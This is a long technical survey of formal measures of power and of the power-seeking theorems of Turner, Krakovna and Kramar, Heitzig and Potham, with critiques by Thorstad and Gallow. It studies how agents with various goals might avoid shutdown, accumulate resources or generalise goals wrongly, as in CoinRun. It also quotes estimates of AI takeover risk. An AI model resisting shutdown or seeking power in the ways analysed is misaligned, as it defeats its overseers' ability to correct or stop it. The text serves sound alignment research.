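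Their other example concerns the states visited on the way to a final one. A traveller spends a day in one of two towns and then moves for good to one of two others. On a package tour, the choice of the first town fixes the second, while an independent traveller chooses each separately. Empowerment is 1 bit for both travellers at every horizon, since each could be in either of two towns on any given day. But only the independent traveller can always combine the best first town with the best second one. With γ at 0.5 and uniform rewards, POWER is 0.667 for the independent traveller and 0.617 for the package tourist.

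Turner and colleagues concede that one could adjust empowerment to handle such cases, perhaps by measuring the channel capacity from actions to whole trajectories, the sequences of states an agent passes through. They prefer POWER because it is defined in terms of optimal value. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner says only that POWER is a formalism that "seems better" than empowerment.

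Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) give a trajectory-based definition in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They measure capacity over a whole window of time and let each action depend on everything that has happened so far. In a deterministic world, the result is the logarithm of the number of trajectories the agent can choose between. Over three steps, the tethered agent has five trajectories, because it can't be away twice in a row, and the free agent has eight. The package tourist has two and the independent traveller has four. The van's score no longer drops at even horizons. Turner's suggestion therefore works on all of these examples.

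The discounted closed-loop definition in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, which uses the agent's state at one random future moment, fixes only some of these problems. As γ approaches 1, the tethered state scores 0.32 bits and the free state 1 bit, because finding the tethered agent at home is weak evidence about which policy it chose. The van's score approaches 0.5 bits. But both travellers still score 1 bit, because observing once which of two towns a traveller is in can give at most 1 bit of information.

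| State | POWER, γ near 1 | Empowerment, any horizon | Capacity to three-step trajectories | Capacity to one random moment, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Tethered | 0.58 | 1 bit | 2.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Free | 0.67 | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1 bit |

Counting trajectories can favour options that are useless to the person, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with an assistant and a person who has four possible goals. The assistant can make the controls for those goals work, or it can disable them and activate a board of seven switches that affect nothing else. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which gives 8³ trajectories, or 9 bits. With working controls, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises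 the person's empowerment therefore chooses the board, and the person cannot reach any of the goals. Adding more switches can make the difference in empowerment arbitrarily large.

POWER avoids this mistake only if the reward prior is right. If the prior covers just the four goals, the working controls rank higher. If every state, including every pattern of switches, gets an independent random reward, the board again ranks higher, because a patient person can reach 128 patterns with it and only five states without it.

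### The price of averaging over goals

The reward prior can overturn even the ranking of the three states. Suppose the prior puts all its weight on one goal, being in the terminal state. That state then has a POWER of 1, and the tethered and free states, from which the agent cannot reach it, have a POWER of 0. If the terminal state represents death, the dead agent has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues raise this problem, and their theorems handle it by comparing each prior with its rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to different states. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said he expected that, in fairly simple environments, power under a uniform distribution over goals would correlate well with real-world power, but he offered no measurements.

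Long horizons shrink the differences in POWER between states, much as they do for empowerment. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move in either direction between two states in one step, the POWER of those states differs by at most 1 − γ. On the eleven-cell floor with γ at 0.99, neighbouring cells therefore differ by at most 0.01, and as γ approaches 1, the POWER of every cell approaches 11/12. This seems right for a robot with unlimited patience, which loses nothing by starting in the dead end. But it means that POWER gives a very patient agent a reason to prefer one state to another only where it might be unable to get back.

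Computing POWER exactly is infeasible in most environments, because it requires an optimal policy for every reward function the prior allows, and there are usually infinitely many. Turner and colleagues provide code for small deterministic cases. One could estimate POWER by averaging over a sample of goals, though each would still need its own optimal policy. Turner told AXRP that a related method, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve random goals, needed only one such goal in fairly large environments. That is encouraging for preventing unintended damage, but it does not show how accurately a small sample would estimate POWER.

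### Agents that cannot play perfectly

An optimal policy wins the lottery, because some choice of ticket would win, but nobody would say that you have the power to win it. Empowerment has the same problem with Cannell's example of strings of characters that unlock cryptocurrency. Turner and colleagues discuss the problem in an appendix, using the example of an agent that must choose between two rooms. Each room offers a number of actions equal to a one followed by ten billion zeros. In the left room, half of the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. In the right room, one action leads to outcome 3, one to outcome 4, and the rest to outcome 5.

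If rewards are uniformly distributed and the agent stays with its outcome forever, the left room has a long-run POWER of 2/3 and the right room 3/4. Empowerment is also higher in the right room, at 1.58 bits compared with 1 bit in the left. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two special actions, so for that agent the right room has only one outcome.

To capture this, Turner and colleagues introduce a function, pol, that takes a goal and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent would actually follow, roughly the best one it knows. They then replace optimal value with the value of that policy:

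$$
\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_D(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\gamma)\,V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s')\right]
$$

Here *s′* is the state that follows the policy's first action from *s*, the average is over goals and chance, and one takes a limit when γ is 1. Before the agent has learned anything, it acts at random whatever its goal, and its POWER at the start is 1/2. Once it can find outcomes 1, 2 and 5, its POWER at the start is 3/4, the average value of the largest of three random numbers. At this stage its POWER is 2/3 in the left room and 1/2 in the right room, the reverse of their ranking under perfect play. If it could find all five outcomes, its POWER at the start would be 5/6.

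An agent can therefore gain power by learning as well as by moving somewhere better. This is close to Cannell's suggestion of counting only the actions an agent could feasibly work out. The difficulty is now in specifying pol, which requires knowing what the agent would do for every goal it might have.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, built a metric around such a model of a limited agent. They want robots to increase people's power without guessing what anyone's goal is. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach. For each goal *g*, the robot's model of human behaviour predicts how the person would pursue it, and $C_g(s)$ is the resulting probability of success, discounted for delay. The person's *individual power* is

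$$
I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}
$$

A later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), uses axioms to derive this formula for combining goals. One axiom is that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, and another is that power adds up across independent situations.

Someone who can bring about any one of *k* goals for certain scores log₂ *k* bits. The exponent ζ determines how much unreliable options count. Suppose a person can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, so that four outcomes are attainable with probability 1/2 each. If ζ is 1, the person scores 1 bit, the same as for a choice between two certain outcomes. If ζ is 2, the person scores 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to exceed 1 because they think reliable control should count for more. They recommend 2, partly because it makes the scale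 symmetric, with complete control over *k* outcomes scoring log₂ *k* and pure chance among *k* equally likely outcomes scoring −log₂ *k*.

Individual power is closely related to POWER. Suppose a person makes one decision, which leads permanently to one of *N* outcomes, each a possible goal. If the reward prior assigns a reward of 1 to one outcome picked at random and 0 to the rest, POWER is the person's average chance of success. If ζ is 1 and there is no discounting, individual power is therefore the logarithm of the product of *N* and POWER.

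In this single-decision setting, Heitzig and Potham prove that empowerment never exceeds individual power, provided that ζ is 1 and the person always takes the best action for the goal. Let $m_s$ be the highest probability that any action gives to outcome *s*, and let *Z* be the sum of these numbers, so that individual power is log₂ *Z*. Dividing each $m_s$ by *Z* gives a probability distribution *q* over outcomes. No action makes any outcome more than *Z* times as likely as *q* does. For any probabilities π with which the person might use the actions, it follows that

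$$
\mathbb{I}_\pi(a;s) \;\le\; \sum_a \pi(a)\sum_s p(s\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{q(s)} \;\le\; \log_2 Z
$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information between action and outcome. The first inequality holds because the middle expression is smallest when *q* is the true overall distribution of outcomes. Since the bound holds for every π, it holds for the maximum, which is empowerment. On the slippery floor, where the robot gets the cell it chose nine times in ten, empowerment is 0.53 bits and individual power is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85.

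This supports the proxy claim in a narrow case. When any outcome might be the goal and the agent chooses perfectly, raising empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for goal attainment. But the proof compares ordinary empowerment with a version of the metric ruled out by Heitzig and Potham's axioms, which require ζ to be greater than 1. For larger ζ, Heitzig and Potham prove the inequality only for a modified empowerment that subtracts a penalty for noise. They conjecture that something similar holds for sequences of decisions.

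The inequality also fails once people make mistakes. In a standard model of imperfect choice, a person facing *k* options picks the right one with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$, where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β at 3 and ζ at 2, the figures are:

| Options | Chance of the right choice | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
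| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

Heitzig and Potham show that individual power peaks near $(e^\beta - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ options, about 19 here, whereas a robot maximising empowerment would keep adding options. Human error alone does not produce the peak, because if ζ were 1, every extra option would still raise individual power slightly, however often the person chose wrongly.

The result is only as good as the model of the person, and Heitzig and Potham do not always aim for realism. To give the robot a reason to make promises, they assumed in the 2025 version that the person expects the robot to take the worst action it has not promised to avoid. They tested that version in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way without knowing the goal. A robot rewarded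 for the number of cells the person could reach would have had reason to do the same, so the test does not distinguish the new metric from older ones.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a bound in the other direction, in which individual power sets a minimum for empowerment over many steps. If no trajectory satisfies two goals, a person who can reliably attain any of *N* goals must have at least log₂ *N* bits of trajectory empowerment. An observer could infer the person's goal from the result, and that information can reach the observer only through the person's actions. The minimum is lower when control is less reliable, but it still rises with individual power. High empowerment doesn't guarantee high individual power, as the board of switches shows. The single-decision proof avoids this problem by treating every outcome as a possible goal, so all control over outcomes is useful for some goal.

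Even then, the measures often disagree about which state is better. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, with one decision per state, eight actions and five outcomes, all of them possible goals. With ζ at 1 and perfect choices, the rankings by empowerment and by individual power had an average Kendall correlation of 0.58, meaning they agreed on about 79% of pairs of states, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

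A list of goals is also, in effect, a reward prior. Individual power counts each goal once, so a list with a thousand versions of living by the sea and one of being healthy gives far more weight to living by the sea. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and suggest making every possible state of the world a goal. The weights would then depend on how finely the robot's world model divides outcomes such as living by the sea into separate states.

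## Turner's theorems on what most reward functions favour

Power as measured by POWER depends on the reward prior. Turner and colleagues' theorems about what "most" goals favour avoid relying on a particular prior by comparing every prior with rearranged versions of itself.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made an earlier formal attempt in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They model a universe divided into regions, where an agent's actions use up resources and sometimes yield them, and the agent can use what it gathers in one region for its plans in another. They show that an agent that doesn't care what happens in one region, perhaps the one where people live, will generally not leave that region alone if it can extract more useful resources there than it uses up in the process. But they assume that resources exist and that the agent's goal depends on having them, which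 is much of what a theorem about instrumental convergence ought to explain. Turner and colleagues assume only states, actions and rewards.

### Swapping rewards

Suppose an agent can enter room A and stay there forever, or take a corridor to rooms B and C and stay forever in whichever it prefers. The agent is very patient, so only the final room matters. If the rooms carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, there are six possible arrangements:

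| Room A | Room B | Room C | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Room A |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Room A |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Corridor |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Corridor |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Corridor |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Corridor |

Turner and colleagues call such a set of arrangements an *orbit*. In any orbit, at least as many arrangements favour the corridor as favour room A, because of what happens when the rewards of rooms A and B are exchanged. The top row becomes the third and the second row becomes the fourth, so each arrangement that favours room A is paired with a different one that favours the corridor. The corridor's lead comes from the last two rows, where room C is best.

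The same exchange works on a reward prior. Someone may be certain that the agent's only goal is to be in room A. The orbit of that prior has three members, one certain of A, one certain of B and one certain of C, and the corridor is better under two of them. In general, for any two quantities *f* and *g* that depend on the prior *D*, Turner and colleagues write

$$
f(D)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;g(D)
$$

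when, in the orbit of every prior, at least as many members make *f* larger than *g* as make it smaller. This gives each arrangement the same weight, whether or not anybody would ever build an agent with that goal.

Their Proposition 6.9 extends the argument to worlds where the agent keeps moving. It describes a possible future by how often the agent visits each state, counting a visit *t* steps ahead as γ to the power *t*. The value of a future is then the sum, over all states, of visits times reward. Let $F_a$ be the set of futures open to an agent that takes action *a* in state *s*. This set *contains a copy* of $F_{a'}$ if some swap φ, which exchanges certain states in pairs and leaves the others alone, turns every future in $F_{a'}$ into a future in $F_a$. When it does, two results follow for every discount rate from 0 to 1:

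$$
\mathbb{P}_D(s,a,\gamma)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{P}_D(s,a',\gamma)
$$

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\text{POWER}_D(s_a,\gamma)\right]\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\text{POWER}_D(s_{a'},\gamma)\right]
$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_D(s,a,\gamma)$ is the probability that *a* is an optimal action, and $s_a$ is the state it leads to. The optimality result requires that the agent can reach the states beyond *a* and *a′* only by taking one of those actions, so that the swap does not change the value of its other actions. The POWER result requires that the agent cannot return to *s* after taking *a′*.

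The proof uses the exchange of rooms again. If *a′* is strictly better than *a* under some reward function, swapping the rewards according to φ makes *a* strictly better. Let *f* be the best future after *a′* before the swap. Its swapped version is available after *a* and is now worth what *f* was worth before. Every future after *a′* is now worth what its copy after *a* used to be worth, which was less than the old value of *f*.

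In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent at a junction has three actions. Going right leads to a room with two states, and the agent can stay in either, like the free agent of the previous section. Going left leads to a room where it can stay in one state but only visit the other, like the tethered agent. The third action shuts the agent down permanently. The futures on the right contain a copy of those on the left, so in every orbit, going right is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left. With independent uniform rewards and γ near 1, going right is optimal for 47% of reward functions, going left for 29% and shutting down for 24%.

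In a deterministic world, a copy also means that the agent can reach at least as many states after *a* as after *a′*, in any given number of steps. The swap turns every route open after *a′* into an equally long route open after *a*, and routes that ended in different states still end in different states. Where the proposition applies, then, the action that most reward functions favour never leads to a state with less empowerment. This supports the convergence claim, but only for a single choice between two actions.

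### Where patient agents end up

Exact copies are hard to find because the futures must match step by step. Turner and colleagues obtain a more widely usable result for agents that maximise average reward, which depends only on long-run behaviour. A *recurrent state distribution* gives the share of time an agent spends in each state in the long run. An agent that settles in one room spends all its time there, and one that alternates between two rooms spends half its time in each. Let RSD(*s*) be the set of all such distributions an agent can bring about from *s*, and let *L* and *M* be two sets of these distributions.

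Theorem 6.13 has two conditions. *L* must contain a copy of *M*, and the distributions in *L* and *M* must share no states with any distribution outside them that is uniquely best for some goal. If both hold, then

$$
\mathbb{P}_D(L,\text{average})\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{P}_D(M,\text{average})
$$

where each side is the probability that some distribution in the set maximises average reward. Most reward functions, in other words, lead patient agents towards larger sets of final outcomes.

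Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single resting place. Let *x* be a state the agent can reach and stay in, and let $e_x$ be the distribution that spends all its time there. If there is at least one other such state, then

$$
\mathbb{P}_D(\text{RSD}(s)\setminus\{e_x\},\text{average})\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{P}_D(\{e_x\},\text{average})
$$

and if there are at least two others, the reverse inequality fails. So patient agents tend not to end up in any particular resting place.

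Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the game's rules but discard its scoring and allow any reward function. In their example, going left means immediate death, after which the screen shows the final position forever. The player can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes by going right. Most reward functions therefore favour going right, even though few resemble the game's real score.

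However, this result covers only immediate death. Each "game over" screen shows a different final position, so later deaths are different states and count among the outcomes that going right keeps available. Even a player who most prefers the screen showing Pac-Man dead in the far corner goes right.

The argument about shutdown has the same form. If shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, an agent that wants to end up anywhere else must avoid it. Turner and colleagues conclude that "average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible." This conclusion depends on modelling shutdown as one state. Suppose states also describe the rest of the world, and an agent's goal is to have a bridge standing. "Switched off, with the bridge built" and "switched off, with no bridge" are then different states. The corollary applies to each separately,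 so it does not guarantee that the agent will avoid shutdown once the bridge is finished.

Corollary 6.14 also applies to the state with the most empowerment, if the agent can stay there. On the eleven-cell floor, that state is the centre of the room under a two-step measure, and the empowerment maximiser settles there. The corollary implies that most reward functions favour settling somewhere else. Turner and colleagues note that most goals give a robot no reason to idle in the middle of a room, though they may well give it a reason to pass through. The theorem therefore counts against the strong version of the convergence claim, on which agents with ordinary goals copy the empowerment maximiser's whole plan, even though people often cite it in support of convergence on power-seeking.

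### More power, but out of the way

It might seem true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER, since POWER measures how well an optimal agent can do. Turner and colleagues disprove this with a small counterexample. The following map reproduces their figures:

```
Start --- north ------> Inn ---> Fork
Start --- north-east -> Fork
Fork ---> Village A
Fork ---> Village B
```

Each arrow takes one day to follow, and there is no way back. A traveller can stay at the inn for as long as they like or walk on to the fork. They cannot stay at the fork, and they must remain in whichever village they choose. Rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is near 1.

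| | North, to the inn | North-east, to the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Places to settle afterwards | 3 | 2 |
| POWER of the next state | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Share of reward functions that favour the action | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Empowerment of the next state over one step | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Empowerment over two or more steps | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The inn has more POWER because a traveller there can settle or go on to either village. But only the third of travellers who like the inn best have a reason to go there. The rest prefer one of the villages, and going via the inn would add a day to their journey.

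The two measures disagree because POWER takes account of how much a traveller loses. A traveller who likes the inn best but has gone straight to the fork loses something every day forever, whereas one who stops at the inn on the way to a village loses only one day. The first loss is rarer but larger, so it outweighs the second in an average but not in a count of reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe this as the difference between the mean and the median.

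An agent that cares only about average reward loses nothing by a day's delay, so both routes are equally good if it is heading to a village. The counterexample also holds for less patient agents. North is optimal for a share 1/2 − γ/6 of reward functions, which is less than half at every discount rate γ above 0. At γ = 0.9, the share is 35%, while the inn has a POWER of 0.73 and the fork 0.67.

Adding villages makes the disagreement worse. With *k* villages beyond the fork and γ near 1, the inn's POWER is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2) and the fork's is *k*/(*k* + 1), so the inn always has more. But only one reward function in *k* + 1 favours going to the inn, so with 99 villages, 99% of reward functions favour the fork, even though it has less POWER.

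This map is a counterexample to any general theorem that optimal agents tend to choose the action with more POWER. Rearranging the prior does not help, because a prior that draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution is unchanged by any swap of states. Its orbit therefore has only one member, which favours the fork. Turner had once hoped for such a theorem. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a correction to Turner's early work, concedes that one of the first results was "a bit tautological" but gives "a pretty good chance" that the theorem exists in full generality.

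Empowerment fails in the same way. It is equal for the two routes at a horizon of one step and higher for the inn at every longer horizon. An empowerment maximiser with a longer horizon therefore walks to the inn and stays there, though this is optimal for only one goal in three.

Neither of the positive results applies to the choice at the start. The inn's futures do not contain a copy of the fork's, because every journey to a village via the inn arrives a day later. Theorem 6.13 concerns where agents end up, and both routes lead to both villages. Turner and colleagues can prove that the two rankings agree when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. They think such choices are fairly common where actions are irreversible.

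### From perfect agents to trained ones

These results concern optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker property. A decision-maker is *retargetable* from one set of options to another if rearranging its parameters, such as the rewards it responds to, can switch its choice from the first set to the second. Suppose there are *n* rearrangements, each of which switches the choice to the larger set for every parameter setting that favours the smaller one, and different rearrangements never produce the same setting. Then in each orbit, at least *n* settings favour the larger set for every one that favours the smaller.

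In the three-room example, *n* is 2, because one can exchange room A with either B or C. This gives the table's ratio of four to two. With a hundred rooms at the end of the corridor, the ratio would be at least a hundred to one.

An agent can be retargetable without being intelligent. One that always heads for the worst room is retargetable, and it too takes the corridor in four of the six arrangements. The theorem does not apply to an agent that takes the nearest door whatever the rewards are, because that agent is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli cover ways of choosing that range from optimal to random, and use the theorem to reason about agents that learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Turner's *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* extends the argument beyond the original setting of states and rewards to any agent that maximises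 expected utility over finite sets of lotteries.

This breadth makes the result more useful and shows that it does not depend on the agent understanding the value of power. An agent heading for the worst room takes the corridor because two of the three rooms are at that end.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the argument to goals an agent might pick up in training. They assume the agent learns some reward function, though not necessarily the one its trainers used. The candidates are all the reward functions for which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both candidates. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

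Suppose a trained agent is in a state it has never seen, can reach only other unseen states, and has one action that shuts it down. We can't tell from its behaviour in training how it values these states, so rearranging their rewards turns one candidate goal into another. If shutdown is best under one candidate goal, we can swap the shutdown reward with the reward of a place the agent can keep returning to. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once in this model, so after the swap it does better by staying on if its discounted number of visits to that place is more than 1. With *n* such places, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the candidate goals favour avoiding shutdown.

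How many places qualify depends on the agent's patience. If the agent can reach a place in *d* steps and then remain there, the discounted number of visits is

$$
\frac{\gamma^{\,d-1}}{1-\gamma}
$$

With γ at 0.5, this exceeds 1 only for places one step away. With γ at 0.9, it does so for places up to 22 steps away, and with γ at 0.99, up to 459. An agent with four qualifying places avoids shutdown for at least 80% of candidate goals, and an agent with 99 does so for at least 99%.

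Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and invite others to relax them. One is that no reward is negative. This matters because shutdown ends the stream of rewards. If every state gave the agent a reward of −1 per step, the best plan would be to shut down at once, and swapping rewards between states would not change that.

Another is that training picks the agent's goal at random from all the candidates. The two goals in the CoinRun example are simple rules that carry over from one level to the next. But the candidates also include every possible assignment of rewards to unseen states, such as one that rewards standing beside a particular pixel on a level nobody has played. These arbitrary assignments vastly outnumber simple rules, so a random draw would almost always pick an arbitrary assignment. Networks trained on CoinRun evidently learned something closer to a simple rule, since they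 ran to the end of new levels. The theorem shows that behaviour in training does not by itself rule out goals that would lead the agent to resist shutdown. It gives the probability of such a goal only if training is equally likely to produce any of the candidates.

### How much does the counting tell us?

David Thorstad has made the general version of this objection, and criticised the theorems as a group in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In the 2026 paper, Thorstad argues that rearrangements of an agent's values are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, so we can't predict what it will do from the fact that most rearrangements would make it avoid shutdown. The number of such rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the rearranged sets of values, but Thorstad doubts that this is true of an agent that learns well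 from reasonably good training.

His example is someone who sees an old lady crossing the road and values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives someone who would rather rob her, but that does not mean he came close to being that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes greatly increases the number of rearrangements of the values that favour a crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit one.

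Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the symmetry proof does not measure how hard it is to write a good reward function.

Turner has also argued that a preference for simple goals would not remove the problem. If a short program computes a goal that favours shutdown, a slightly longer program can compute the same goal and then swap two states. If the extra instructions take ten bits, and each additional bit halves a goal's probability, the rearranged goal is at least 1/1,024 as likely as the original. This shows that simple goals are not all safe, but it falls far short of showing that most of the likely goals are dangerous.

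Thorstad's confidence in moral learning is also open to question. He reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. Turner had answered this kind of argument in the 2022 thesis, noting that an AI may know what people want and still not do it unless its aims match theirs. A model's stated refusal is stronger evidence of what it understands than of what it would do. The disagreement is about what training produces, and counting rearrangements cannot resolve it.

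Thorstad's second challenge is that the count depends on how someone models the environment. At the junction where an agent can go left, go right or shut down, the shutdown state could be replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave it. If Dreamland has enough states, it contains a copy of everything available in the other two rooms, so most reward functions favour entering it. With twenty states and independent uniform rewards, about 87% of reward functions send a patient agent there, compared with 24% for the single shutdown state.

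Thorstad argues that if the result reliably predicts how real agents behave, their designers could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. If it doesn't, because a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same, then we can't infer much from representing shutdown as a single state either.

One can resist the first half of the dilemma, because a real Dreamland would have to run on computers that somebody could unplug, and an agent that wanted to stay there would have a reason to protect them. The second half is harder to answer. Counting outcomes in a way that predicts behaviour requires grouping the states that an agent is likely to value alike, which requires knowing something about its goals. Heitzig and Potham's list of possible goals had the same weakness, since a thousand versions of living by the sea could outweigh good health.

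Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown also doesn't show that it would harm people. Thorstad notes that more POWER helps an agent achieve whatever goals it has, which might include saving whales. He adds that an agent may not use every means that would help it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. This example is less damaging to Turner's theorems than to looser arguments, because a reward function in the theorems represents everything the agent cares about, including any scruples. But that still leaves open how likely an agent is to have scruples.

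Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they say they do not yet understand if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Conflict might arise even without hostile goals. If an AI's rewards could depend on a person's position as well as its own, a randomly drawn goal would nearly always give the AI a stake in where that person was. An AI whose goal did not concern the person's position would have less reason to interfere, unless the person was in its way.

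Some philosophers think a modest form of instrumental convergence survives these criticisms. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a response to Thorstad, defends instrumental convergence but argues that it supports only limited predictions about future agents.

Turner's assessment has changed a good deal. In the 2022 thesis, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%. In a note added in May 2023 to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the essay that introduced many readers to the theorems, Turner called it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment."

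Turner's reason is that the theorems describe agents that find the best policy for a reward function. In practice, reward is a signal that adjusts a network's parameters during training, and the resulting agent need not pursue reward or even represent it. The note recommends the work on retargetable decision-makers as a more realistic treatment. Turner has also said that the theorems remain interesting when applied to goals that an agent represents internally and uses in planning. They would then apply only to agents that have such goals, and the first simplifying assumption Krakovna and Kramar list is that the agent learns a goal during training.

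## Gallow and Tarsney on agents with randomly drawn goals

The theorems of Turner and colleagues describe an agent that adds up rewards for the states it passes through. Many goals, such as having a promise kept or a story end a certain way, cannot be expressed as a sum of scores for separate moments. Two philosophers, J. Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney, have asked how far instrumental convergence still holds if a goal can be any scoring of complete outcomes. Both draw the goal at random, to represent ignorance about it, and assume that the agent maximises *expected utility*, the average of the possible outcomes' scores, weighted by probability. Gallow concludes that the thesis is mostly false, and Tarsney that it contains an important truth with limited uses.

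Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. A *world* is a complete history of everything, and Sia's desires assign each world a number. In a choice among *n* acts, an act is a convergent means if the probability that Sia takes it is above 1/*n*. This is a low threshold, since an act can meet it even if Sia probably won't take that act.

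The test concerns what Sia would do and not what it would help her to have, which is the distinction behind Thorstad's example of the bank robbery. (Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal in the first place.)

### A single choice

Gallow calls Sia's desires *sampled randomly* if every world has the same expected value, each world's value is as likely to fall a given distance above that expected value as below it, and the values she gives different worlds are independent of each other. Sia is then as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, whatever the acts are. This is because flipping every world's value about the expected value turns any desires that favour A into equally likely desires that favour B.

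An act is the best on a menu only if it beats every other act, and it has a 50% chance of beating any given one. So in a single choice no act has more than a 50% chance of being best, and with only two acts there is no convergence.

With three or more acts, uncertainty makes a difference. Suppose that Sia's values for all worlds come independently from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ, which Gallow calls *sampling normally*. The expected utility of an act is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averages vary less than single values do. If act A leads to world *W* with probability $P_A(W)$, the standard deviation of its expected utility is

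$$
\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}
$$

Acts with more predictable results therefore have more widely spread expected utilities, which makes them more likely to come out best and also more likely to come out worst. Here are three acts that lead to separate worlds:

| Act | Possible results | Standard deviation | Chance of being the best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 world | σ | 38% |
| Coin toss | 2 equally likely worlds | 0.71σ | 33% |
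| Four-way lottery | 4 equally likely worlds | 0.50σ | 29% |

Gallow gives the same three percentages for an example of his own. The certain act's percentage is about five points above one in three, but each of the other acts still beats it half the time.

This result holds only for what Gallow calls *grand world* decisions, in which worlds are detailed enough to record what Sia did, so no world can follow from two different acts. He argues that real decisions are like this. For example, an agent that loves calculating the digits of π might not want to stop to turn humanity's atoms into something else. In a grand world decision with *n* acts, random sampling also guarantees each act at least a (1/2)^(*n* − 1) chance of being best, which is 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four. The bias can be severe when there are many acts. If nine acts have certain results and a tenth is almost wholly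 unpredictable, the tenth is best about once in 512 cases, compared with one in ten if all the acts were equally likely to be best.

Gallow doubts that a preference for predictable acts favours the instrumental means Bostrom lists. Cognitive enhancement, for example, seems to leave more to chance, because Sia cannot foresee what a cleverer version of herself will choose.

### A series of choices

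When one choice leads to another, Sia might be a *resolute* chooser, who picks a complete plan and sticks to it, or a *sophisticated* one, who predicts what she will want to do later and takes that as given. Gallow finds that both kinds lean towards acts that allow more choices later, other things being equal.

In Gallow's main example, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Suppose there are ten prizes, with values drawn from the same bell curve. Each of the ten complete plans then has a 10% chance of being best, so none is more popular than any other. But nine of them start with waiting, so 90% of agents wait on the first day. As with the hall and its nine exits, most agents keep their options open at first. The 50% limit applies to whole plans and does not limit how many of them share a first step.

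A reader pressed this point in 2023, when Gallow posted a draft called *Instrumental Convergence?* on LessWrong. The reader imagined that Sia has a million time steps in which she can make small changes to the world, or use one step to improve her technology and then make larger changes. Any given plan that starts with technology has only an even chance of beating any given plan that doesn't, yet nearly all the best plans might start with it. Gallow replied that there are two opposing biases in such a case. More plans begin by gaining power, but their results are less predictable, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

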